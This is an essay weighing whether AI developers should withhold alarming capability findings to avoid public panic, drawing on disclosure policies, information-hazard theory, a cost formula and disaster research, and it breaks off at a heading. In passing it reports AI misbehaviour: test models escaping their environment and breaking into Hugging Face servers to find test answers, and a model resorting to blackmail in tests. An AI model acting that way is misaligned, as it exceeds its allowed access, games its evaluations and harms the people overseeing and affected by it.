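# Should alarming findings about AI capabilities be withheld to avoid public panic?

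## What would be withheld, from whom, and for what reason?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Occasionally a test finds something alarming, and the company, which learns of it first, must decide whom to tell. Any government it tells faces the same decision. One argument for not telling the public is that the news would cause panic. That argument is much older than AI. The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, described officials who deny the public knowledge "on the presumption that people cannot handle bad news", and a company with an alarming test result could reason the same way.

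### How a developer comes to know first

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what dangerous-capability tests look for: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Testers may put a fixed set of questions to a model (a benchmark), try to coax harmful behaviour out of it (red-teaming), or compare how well people do a task with and without its help (an uplift study). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, then test whether a model has them. One such threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),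 by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies of this general kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said before broadly releasing its Astra model that it had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area.

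Tests can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. The Singapore document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and it notes that some developers have warned only that they could not rule one out. An alarming finding may therefore be only a well-founded doubt, which is awkward to announce and easy to withhold.

Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but for an unreleased one they depend on what the developer chooses to show them. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced it on 7 April, so for six weeks the public had neither the model nor an announcement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic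 and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that such models face limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose, among other things, how far an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, how long it works without human steering, and roughly how many employees can use it.

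A model can also pose risks before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that someone may steal the model, staff may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended. People outside the company bear part of that risk without knowing the model exists.

### Findings and incidents

A capability finding is evidence, usually from testing, that an AI system can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done so outside the test. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. They also found that it could discover and exploit unknown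 flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody had suffered an attack, but such attacks had become much easier to make.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted against its developer's intentions in a way that could have caused harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

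A finding can stay secret longer than an incident, since it may sit in a company's files with no trace outside. An incident tends to leave a victim, who can go public. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in the week before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. A victim also has a stronger claim than the public to be told, because it has systems to repair. Withholding a finding is therefore easier to justify than withholding an incident, and harder to detect.

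### From silence to false reassurance

Withholding means keeping a finding from the public by silence, delay, vagueness or false reassurance. These are very different acts, and a reason that excuses one may not excuse another.

Total silence is the simplest form of withholding. According to a New York Times report relayed by CryptoSlate, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stole details of its technology. Executives told the staff but not the public or the police. This was a theft, not a finding about what AI can do, but it shows that a company can keep something from the public even when its whole workforce knows.

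A developer may instead tell only the government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, under which the company aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches a critical capability that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company decides what to tell them. This is better than silence because somebody with the power to act then knows, but the public still cannot judge whether the government acts or how well.

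How serious a delay is depends on what people are doing in the meantime. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, so people were using the model without knowing what the tests had found. A delay with a fixed end, during which somebody repairs the fault, is different from one that lasts until the developer feels ready.

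A vague statement gives the public little information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of publicity for an outside review of a developer: no information, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. The bare statement names the developer, the purpose and the dates but leaves out every finding, so a reader could take it for good news or bad. Vagueness can be hard to tell from an honest first account, however. Three days after OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face breach, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller one. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary and promised a technical report, which it published in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that report disclosed that the company had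 missed several earlier warning signs. The episode looks more like a short delay than vagueness.

False reassurance is the most extreme form of withholding. Clarke collected stock phrases used for it, including "There was never any danger to the public." His example is the US Army's destruction of its chemical weapons. Army representatives said that none of the chemicals could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did, they assured people that the surrounding communities had been in no danger.

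False reassurance gives people a false belief and may lead them to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, whereas silence leaves their existing beliefs, and any habitual caution, in place. False reassurance is also a lie, while silence is at worst a failure to warn. A reason good enough to delay a finding for two weeks may therefore be far too weak to justify saying "everything is under control".

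A developer can also publish its conclusion but keep the method private. This barely counts as withholding, because the public still learns the finding. People who argue for secrecy overlook this option more often than any other.

### Six reasons for secrecy

Fear of panic is seldom the only reason for withholding a finding. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption in 2026, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the problem as how to warn the public without fuelling panic or helping adversaries. Causing panic and helping adversaries are separate concerns, and there are at least four others.

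Attackers may learn from what a developer publishes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full transcripts of tests can reveal details of particular pathogens or gaps in a model's safeguards. Rival states may learn that there is something worth stealing, and METR grants that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides "some degree of security through obscurity". Competitors may learn commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that facts about a company's internal models could reveal how it divides its computing power or show, well before release, that it has begun to train a new model.

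Legal liability can be a reason either to withhold a finding or to publish it. A published admission can help a plaintiff or prompt a regulator to investigate, but so can an internal memo proving that the company knew of a danger and kept quiet. Embarrassment is the least creditable reason for withholding and probably a common one. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a laboratory may sit on a result because an unsolved problem looks bad, or because the remedy is expensive and outsiders would ask why the laboratory had not adopted it. Fear of a backlash may be another reason. After Anthropic published test results in which its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail, Fortune (2025) thought it likely that other developers would become less forthcoming to avoid a similar reaction.

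These reasons have different limits. Fear of attackers justifies withholding only information that an attacker could use, and often only until somebody has fixed the flaw. Commercial secrecy protects the company's interests and carries little weight against a danger to other people. Fear of panic has no similar limit, because the developer can always imagine that the public is not ready. It also sounds public-spirited, so a company can easily use it to hide embarrassment. One way to test the claim is to ask whether the company would publish if it were certain that everyone would stay calm. If it would not, it is withholding the finding for some other reason.

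### The danger and the method

Computer security researchers have long separated the news that a danger exists from the instructions for exploiting it. Since July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement gives the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date on which the maker's 90 days to repair the flaw run out, but no technical detail (Willis, 2025). Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these alerts, was still growing in November 2026, and its newest entries included several unexplained flaws in Apple products.

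Carlini and colleagues did much the same for Mythos Preview. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so the researchers published their general conclusion and described only a handful of flaws in detail. For some of the others they printed a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the evidence when it published the claim. The researchers promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This method lets a developer make a claim that outsiders can check later, without helping attackers in the meantime.

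Biological findings call for more caution because human vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers generally publish their main findings and overall risk levels, share full attack scenarios only within trusted networks, and keep a model's specific weaknesses private until they are fixed or a set time has passed.

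A good reason to hide a method doesn't justify hiding the danger. To use METR's example, people who know that AI can produce convincing fake photographs can distrust photographs without knowing how to make the fakes. The panic argument doesn't apply to methods, because if anything frightens the public, it is the news that a danger exists, and the details of a browser flaw would add little to that fear. An official who cites both attackers and panic to justify silence has usually given one reason for hiding the method and a separate reason for hiding the danger, so the risk of panic must be enough by itself to justify hiding the danger.

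The line between the two is not always clear. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where attackers learn where to look just from the news that something is possible, and it accepts that even a general finding may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new biological threat. Paul Scharre, a security analyst, said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that suppression may make sense when a harmful finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. These exceptions are real, but they depend entirely on what attackers would do and would apply equally if the public were calm.

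### What counts as panic

Panic is acute fear that leads people to flee, or to protect themselves in other ways that ignore other people and make matters worse. Everyday usage is much looser, and so is some scholarship. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) found that sociologists think of panic in two main ways. The older view treats it as an emotion, extreme and groundless fear. The other treats it as behaviour in which people flee and set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes five uses of the word, from the panic attacks that psychiatrists treat to a whole society's unease about modern risks. Aguirre guesses that 5% or less of the research literature on panic is about flight from danger.

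The strict definition includes both the emotion and the behaviour because the argument for silence depends on both. Fear alone does not justify keeping people ignorant. It is often the right response to danger and prompts people to take care, and Quarantelli observes that even terror need not lead to flight. Anger, unlike fear, is usually directed at whoever caused or hid the danger, and a company that fears it is worried about its own position. Voters who demand regulation or a halt to some line of research may be mistaken, but they are using ordinary democratic means, not panicking. Scholars also describe "moral panics", in which part of the public demands protection from a group it sees as dangerous, often without good grounds. Aguirre distinguishes these from panic flight and stresses that the people involved are pursuing ends by means that make sense to them.

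Falling share prices are the hardest case, since newspapers routinely call them panics. An investor who sells because others are about to sell may be calm and right to do so, but the resulting losses can still be severe. Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, and such panics do need separate treatment, because economists have to explain how sensible individual decisions add up to a collective loss.

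Defenders of silence can point to overreaction as well as panic. Overreaction is protective behaviour that does more harm than the danger it responds to, even if each person acts calmly. For example, people who leave home in an orderly way to escape a small risk may meet a larger one on the road. Fear of panic justifies silence only if there is good reason to expect panic or overreaction, if the resulting harm would be greater than the harm of leaving people unwarned, and if no milder course, such as a short delay or publishing a conclusion without its method, would avoid most of that harm. A prediction that people will be frightened, angry or quick to sell does not meet this standard.

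## What is the strongest case for holding back?

The case for keeping an alarming finding from the public has four premises:

1. The news will cause harmful reactions.
2. Those reactions will do more harm than people could avoid by knowing.
3. Whoever holds the news can keep it secret.
4. The holder can judge all of this fairly.

If the first three are true, withholding the finding is the right choice. Outsiders cannot check a finding they have not heard of, so the fourth gives them a reason to trust the judgement of whoever is withholding it on the other three.

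### Harmful reactions to true news

The best evidence for the first premise comes from medicine, and it concerns overreaction rather than panic. In 1995 several studies linked some contraceptive pills to blood clots. According to *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill*, more women then stopped taking the pill, and unintended pregnancies and abortions rose in countries including New Zealand, Britain and Norway. The women who stopped had the sensible aim of protecting their health.

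Thirty years earlier, a British drug-safety official named Inman had worried about a scare of this kind. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes his correspondence with Isabel Gal, a researcher who suspected that hormone-based pregnancy tests could harm the fetus. Inman privately agreed that the tests were "not essential", because non-invasive alternatives existed. But the tests were similar in composition to contraceptive pills, and he thought that a media scare "could easily cause panic among women using oral contraceptives". He later recalled advice not to discuss the matter. The events of 1995 suggest that his fear was reasonable. Even so, women could have switched to another kind of test with little difficulty if someone had told them about the possible harm.

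A second medical case is more disputed. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration required a prominent warning on antidepressants, after trials found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents taking the drugs than in those taking a placebo. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* cites reports that prescriptions then fell while suicidal events among severely depressed people rose, and it describes two patients who refused medication and may have been at greater risk as a result. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reviewed the research behind such claims and concluded that the evidence justified the warning. Experts still disagreed more than fifteen years later about whether the warning had done harm, and an executive predicting the effect of an announcement has much less evidence to work with.

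In both cases, people could easily do harm by stopping a medicine or refusing it. Anyone who wants to withhold an AI finding should be able to name a similarly harmful action that people might take in response. If customers learned that a model can break into banks, they might rush to withdraw their savings. It is much harder to say what people would do to their own detriment if they learned that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Saying that they will panic does not identify a specific action, and disaster researchers have spent decades testing whether people do panic.

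### Bostrom's information hazards

The usual vocabulary for harms of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The best-known types concern misuse. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a "data hazard", and the mere idea of a fission bomb is an "idea hazard". The case for withholding findings to avoid panic depends on other types, in which ordinary people do or suffer harm by reacting to the news.

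One of these is the norm hazard, where information upsets expectations that people need to share. Money, for instance, works only while people expect others to accept it. Bostrom also includes cases where people copy one another into a mistake. In his example, hundreds of drivers on their way to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-in-three chance of remembering the correct way. The third driver sees the first two turn the same way and follows them, as does everyone behind. If the first two were both wrong, which happens one time in nine, everyone gets lost. If fog had hidden the cars ahead, about two-thirds of the drivers would have arrived. Nobody panics or reasons badly, yet the extra information can leave the whole group worse off. People who sell or stockpile after an AI announcement because others are doing so could go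 wrong in the same way.

Four more of Bostrom's types of hazard apply here. A recognition hazard arises when a public statement ends a useful pretence, since people may all know an awkward fact and still carry on as long as nobody says it aloud. A biasing hazard arises when true information feeds a bias that people already have. An evocation hazard comes from the presentation, because a vivid account can set off feelings that a dry one would not. A psychological reaction hazard is the distress itself, including disappointment at bad news and lasting changes of outlook, such as cynicism.

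Bostrom's list shows how true news might do harm, but it cannot establish the first premise, because he deliberately left open how common or serious such harms are. Several of them can also be addressed without withholding the news. Where partial information causes the harm, Bostrom suggests providing more information, and for some biasing hazards he suggests choosing the format and context carefully. An evocation hazard calls for a sober announcement rather than no announcement. Distress is harder to avoid, because some news is painful however it is worded.

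### When knowing is worth little

The second premise is most plausible when people can do nothing about the danger. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose only son has just died in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter telling her arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to the whole world. The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* quotes his view that if an asteroid were certain to cause extinction, "ignorance for the populace is bliss". Sommer expected both policy-makers and the public to overreact, and thought a warning would add the harm from their reactions to a disaster that nobody could prevent.

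Few AI dangers are like this. Bostrom points out that even the dying mother might need the news so that she could change her will. More importantly, public pressure can change a company's behaviour, unlike an asteroid's path. Individuals cannot protect themselves against a model that helps to design pathogens, but voters and customers can press its developer to restrict it, and other laboratories can work on defences. A developer may also be wrong that nothing can help, and if it keeps the finding to itself, it won't hear from an outsider who knows of a remedy.

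A second defence of the premise is that findings may be wrong. A false alarm frightens people as much as a true one and protects nobody. Sommer (2004), in a dissertation on asteroid impacts, discussed the social costs of false positives at length and complained that analysts often treat uncertain costs as zero. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that a laboratory may reasonably hold back preliminary results for a short time if outsiders are likely to misread them, partly so that people will still believe later alarms. This is a good reason to repeat a test before announcing its result, but not to wait for certainty, because testing can't rule out some dangers at all and a developer that waits until it is sure may never announce its findings.

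The third defence is that preparing a remedy takes time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes hypothetical institutions that would withhold a discovery until suitable safety measures existed, while preserving the researchers' claim to have made it first. One of its examples is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud. If a fix will be ready in a month, people may gain little from hearing about the threat immediately, and an announcement that tells them what to do is less likely to frighten them than one that only describes the threat. This is the most persuasive of the three defences because the reason for silence ends when the remedy is ready.

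A promise of confidentiality may also help outside reviewers find dangers in the first place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers may be more willing to admit reviewers who publish no findings, because this limits the legal and reputational risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which criticises Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly work against its developers, acknowledges that publishing such criticism might discourage companies from sharing similar documents. Bostrom cites some evidence for this kind of effect. When the committee that sets US interest rates began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seem to have voiced less dissent. However, this concern is about losing developers' cooperation, not about how the public would react.

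### Whether the secret will hold

The third premise is strongest for an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot test it without the developer's help. The finding may also need to stay secret for only a few weeks, until a fix is ready.

Staff can leak a withheld finding, however. OpenAI's employees knew of the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system, and the story eventually reached a newspaper. Mills's sources included employees who feared that their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. People are more likely to reveal a secret when they think lives depend on it, so the most alarming findings are probably the hardest to keep secret. A rival that builds a similar model may also discover the same ability and announce it.

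Trying to keep something secret can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

### A rule for weighing the premises

Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and a simple calculation can combine them. Suppose that a danger has a chance p of being real and would cause a loss L. If the holder stays silent, the expected loss is p·L, plus the cost of any leak that comes too late for people to protect themselves. If the holder discloses, people can avoid a share a of the loss, but they may overreact. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule. Disclose if:

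p·a·L + r·(T + k·C) > q·C

The left side is the expected harm from withholding the finding, and the right side is the expected harm from disclosing it. The values in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the danger is real | 0.05 |
| a | share of the loss that informed people can avoid | 0.3 |
| L | loss if the danger is real | 1,000 |
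| r | chance of a leak that comes too late for protection | 0.5 |
| T | cost in lost trust after such a leak | 20 |
| k | chance of overreaction after such a leak | 0.05 |
| C | cost of overreaction | 500 |
| q | chance of overreaction after disclosure | 0.02 |

The expected harm from the protection people lose through silence is 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15. The risk of a late leak adds 0.5 × (20 + 0.05 × 500) = 22.5, for a total of 37.5. The expected harm from disclosure is 0.02 × 500 = 10, so disclosure is much better. Silence would be better only if q were above 0.075, nearly four times the assumed value of 0.02.

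Silence is better when a and r are both zero, because the left side is then zero and any chance of overreaction outweighs it. Sommer's asteroid is such a case if the secret is kept perfectly. With these figures, making only one of them zero is not enough. If people are helpless but a leak is as likely as before, the loss from silence is still 22.5, and the chance of a late leak would have to fall below about 22% for silence to be better. If the secret is perfectly safe but people can protect themselves, the loss from silence is 15.

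Uncertainty about the finding matters less than one might expect. If p is ten times smaller, at 0.005, the expected harm from silence is still 24, almost all of it from the risk of a leak. It falls to 1.5, well below the expected harm from disclosure, only if the secret is also safe. When the possible loss is catastrophic, even slight protection is valuable. If L is a million and everything else on the right side stays the same, disclosure is better even without a leak, as long as people can avoid more than one part in 5,000 of the loss.

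A short delay needs its own calculation, because only the harm and leaks that occur during the delay count against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over one month the chance of the danger striking is 0.002 and the chance of a leak is 0.02. Waiting adds about 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 to the expected harm. If having a remedy ready halves the chance of overreaction, from 0.02 to 0.01, waiting also reduces the expected harm by 5. Withholding the finding for a month can therefore be justified even if withholding it permanently is not.

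The rule is crude. C has to cover all the harm a false alarm does, including making later warnings less effective. The rule also ignores any right people may have to the information regardless of the consequences. It is mainly useful for making people who defend withholding findings say which quantity their argument depends on.

### Who does the weighing

The developer usually supplies the numbers used to judge the danger, and there are respectable reasons for this. It has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests, so an outsider working from a summary may misjudge the danger more badly. The developer also stands to lose if the danger is real. Charnock and colleagues argue that identifying worrying uses of an internal model is ultimately in a developer's own interest, because the developer can then deal with them before they lead to a serious incident or regulatory action.

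But disclosure hurts the developer at once, while most of the loss from a hidden danger would fall on other people, and might never come. Charnock and colleagues note that a company which admits its models work with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. They recommend giving the public a summary and regulators the details, but accept that this can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they read. Bostrom calls this kind of risk, which is easy to confuse with a danger to the public, an embarrassment hazard: the holder of the information may suffer distress or damage to its reputation when embarrassing facts come out.

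A developer can get the answer it prefers without lying. In the worked example, raising q from 2% to 8% makes withholding the finding the better choice. Both numbers look small, and nobody can prove either wrong.

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists many motives for keeping safety research private. A laboratory may want customers to see it as the only safe one. It may want a head start in case the law becomes stricter, or it may be waiting until the public cares more and will give it more credit. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them would help competitors. Other reasons are innocent. Researchers may lack time to write up their work or think it too minor to publish, and some worry that future models will learn bad behaviour from published descriptions of it. The post is speculative in places, and it allows that innocent reasons may explain most of the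 unpublished work.

The staff accounts in the post are mixed. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risk. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Former Google DeepMind researchers, in a Financial Times report cited in the post, described growing caution about papers that might help competitors or reflect badly on the company's Gemini model. These accounts are few. None mentions public panic, and only the one from DeepMind gives competition and the company's image as motives.

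Self-interest can affect a finding as well as the decision to publish it. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports that, by the end of 1998, three major studies without drug-industry sponsorship had found a higher risk of clots with the newer contraceptive pills, while three sponsored studies had not. The companies blamed the "pill scare" on poor information and misleading media coverage. They may have been partly right, since the scare did lead to unintended pregnancies, but they had an obvious interest in thinking so. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because the organisation that judges a model's safety also profits from releasing it.

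Outside checks on such judgements seem to be rare, even for published work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for judging claims that a result is too hazardous to publish.

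Giving the decision to a government would not automatically solve the problem. Bostrom observes that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that for many insiders access to secrets is their main source of power. Some critics, however, accuse AI companies of profiting from alarm, and Sommer concluded in a dissertation that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. By the same reasoning, people who stand to benefit from silence should not decide whether to withhold findings. An AI developer may gain from either alarm or silence, so the fourth premise is the weakest of the four.

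## Do people panic when told of danger?

Sociologists have looked for panic in fires, floods, earthquakes and bombed cities since the 1940s and have found very little. Their work is the main evidence against the first premise of the case for withholding findings, that alarming news will cause harmful reactions. But most of it concerns people who faced physical danger, whereas people would usually learn of an AI finding from the news.

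### Nearly 700 field studies

Quarantelli published an influential description of panic in 1954. As Aguirre summarises it, people who panic think only of themselves and run until they believe they are out of danger. Quarantelli called this behaviour "nonsocial" rather than antisocial because these people don't wish anyone harm. He came to think panic was rare and brief.

The Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli helped to found, began sending teams to disasters in 1963, and they found little panic. By the time Quarantelli and Dynes published *Images of Disaster Behavior* (1971), the center had carried out nearly 100 field studies, of events ranging from earthquakes in Chile and Iran to tornadoes in ten American states. One of the two, who had studied panic for twenty years, could name only a small handful of clear cases outside the military in which more than three or four dozen people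 had panicked. By 2002 the center had done nearly 700 field studies, and Quarantelli told Clarke in a letter that he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic in all of them.

This is an expert's impression of a large archive, and nobody has calculated a rate from it. Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters there are no statistics to prove that panic is rare. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) describes two studies in which researchers did count people. P. G. Wood surveyed more than 2,000 people involved in 952 building fires, using interviews and questionnaires. Most had tried to get themselves or others out, fight the fire, or raise the alarm. About 5% had done something that increased their own risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational or antisocial behaviour. Canter and colleagues interviewed 198 people about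 fires in houses, multiple-occupancy buildings and hospitals. Some had wasted time or put themselves in danger, usually because they were acting on uncertain information while the fire spread.

### Two broadcasts and two crowds

Quarantelli named three studies as the most influential on how sociologists think about panic. The oldest concerns *The War of the Worlds*, an American radio drama of 1938 that presented a Martian invasion as a series of news reports. Hadley Cantril's 1940 book about it argued that the listeners who panicked lacked "critical ability", and people still cite it as proof that the public panics easily. Later analysts found that only 12% of the audience had even remotely believed that the programme was news. The book's stories of wild flight came from newspapers, many of them sensational, and not from Cantril's survey. Quarantelli and Dynes mention a survey in which 84%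 of listeners were not disturbed at all. The other 16% of a national audience is still many people, but being disturbed does not mean that they fled.

Decades later a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, which was almost entirely their invention. A systematic survey of the population by Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

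The Swedish case is more like an AI announcement than any fire is, because the danger was technical and invisible and people learned of it only from the media. But hardly anyone believed either programme, so the two broadcasts are weaker evidence than they seem of how people act on alarming news they believe.

Norris Johnson studied people who knew they were in danger during a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, where roughly 1,200 people were in a room with three exits. About 165 people died, and a British newspaper ran the headline "Panic Kills 300". Clarke writes that people at first queued calmly at the two side exits. When smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front or shove weaker ones aside. Auf der Heide adds that in a later survey 76% of the surviving patrons said staff had helped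 them out, and that there was no evidence that anyone was trampled to death.

Efforts to prevent panic may have led to more deaths at the club. Staff and patrons urged one another to stay calm and sometimes played down the danger. The comedians on stage kept performing after the fire was announced, which may be why many people did not take the fire seriously until it was too late. Clarke thinks more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

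Eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, and the press called it a stampede. Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, analysed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and police officers on duty. He found that people had tried to help one another, and that most of the competition came from people struggling to get out of the crush rather than into the concert. Clarke writes that about 25 people fell after the doors opened and others formed a human cordon to protect them, but the pressure from behind was too strong because people at the back did not know that anyone had fallen.

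### The World Trade Center

Almost everyone below the floors where the aircraft struck the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 survived. In a review published a year later, Clarke gives much of the credit to an orderly evacuation. Aguirre cites an analysis of survivors' newspaper accounts, which found that people on the stairs had worked out rules as they went: move in single file, don't talk, don't cut in. Even so, the attacks seemed to many people an obvious case of mass panic, and a construction worker on the 34th floor of the North Tower used those words about the stairwell.

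Clarke suspects that survivors who speak of panic usually mean fear. After American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed in Arkansas in 1999, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard, one passenger told investigators that "panic set in". He then said that he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and that he had let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him.

Clarke chose these cases partly because readers would expect panic in them, so they are vivid but not representative. He also mentions exceptions, such as occasional stampedes at football matches. Researchers who studied bombed cities for the US government after the Second World War found little chaos in Germany or Japan, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo.

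### When people do panic

Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, sets out the conditions for panic flight. People must perceive a sudden and very direct threat to their lives in a small space, and believe that they can still escape by their own efforts but that nobody around them can help. Auf der Heide adds that the exits must seem to be closing. A nightclub or hotel fire may meet all of these conditions, but a disaster that strikes a whole town seldom does. People who see no way out, such as those in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine, tend not to panic.

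A news report that an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen meets almost none of these conditions. The threat to any one reader is uncertain and lies at some unknown time in the future. Readers are not in a confined space with a closing exit, they have nowhere obvious to run, and they have families and neighbours to turn to. They may feel dread or helplessness, but researchers have not seen people trample one another in such circumstances.

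An AI incident could come closer to meeting the conditions for panic. If an AI system seized the controls of a chemical plant, people living next to it would face a direct threat and might have only one road out. But they would also need a warning more than anyone, so this is the worst case in which to stay silent. AI news could most easily meet the condition of a closing exit, if it made depositors think that their bank was about to run out of money.

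Researchers inferred the conditions on this list from the few panics they have found, and they say only that these conditions are usually present. The list is a reasonable guide to where panic is likely, but it cannot prove that panic won't happen elsewhere.

People more often underreact to warnings than panic. According to Auf der Heide, most people first react with disbelief, then look for confirmation from broadcasters, friends or neighbours, and seize on anything vague that lets them conclude they are safe. Quarantelli and Dynes found that getting people to leave was a far greater problem than stopping them from fleeing in panic, and many residents stayed at home even before major hurricanes. Those who do leave mostly look after one another. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of the families who left did so together.

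Auf der Heide notes an exception for unfamiliar or invisible technological threats, such as chemical or radiological accidents. People sometimes treat a vague or inconsistent warning about these threats as if the worst were likely, and may leave without waiting for an order. This could be overreaction, but it isn't panic. The exception matters for AI, which is certainly unfamiliar and invisible. A developer worried about this response has a reason to be specific. A vague announcement could alarm people more than a precise one, even though it may look like a cautious compromise between silence and candour.

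### Loyalty as a cause of death

Recent research supports the finding that panic is rare but revises the account of what people do instead. Aguirre's November 2025 review rejects much of Quarantelli's 1954 description. Even when fleeing, most people remain concerned about others. Mawson (2005) had already argued that people under threat move towards familiar people and places, which may not be safe, rather than simply away from danger.

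Looking for companions before escaping can be deadly. Aguirre and colleagues studied the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, in which 100 of 465 people died. When the fire started, many of the women were near the stage and the men from their groups were at the bar. They moved towards each other through thick smoke instead of heading for the nearest exits. The larger a group was, the greater its members' chance of dying (a correlation of 0.86), while people who had come alone had the lowest death rate. Features of the building, including flammable foam and narrow exits, also contributed to the deaths. But many died because they looked for their friends, which is almost the opposite of panic.

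Strangers can become loyal to one another too. Drury and colleagues collected evidence from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the London bombings of July 2005, and found that people felt united by the experience and took risks to help others they had never met. Another interview study, *Everyone for themselves*, found more solidarity and less "panic" behaviour among survivors who had identified strongly with the crowd around them than among those who had not. It also found that the emergency itself could create this shared identity. The study covered 11 emergencies but only 21 people, so it illustrates how shared identity might explain people's behaviour but is not strong evidence that it does.

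### Who believes in mass panic

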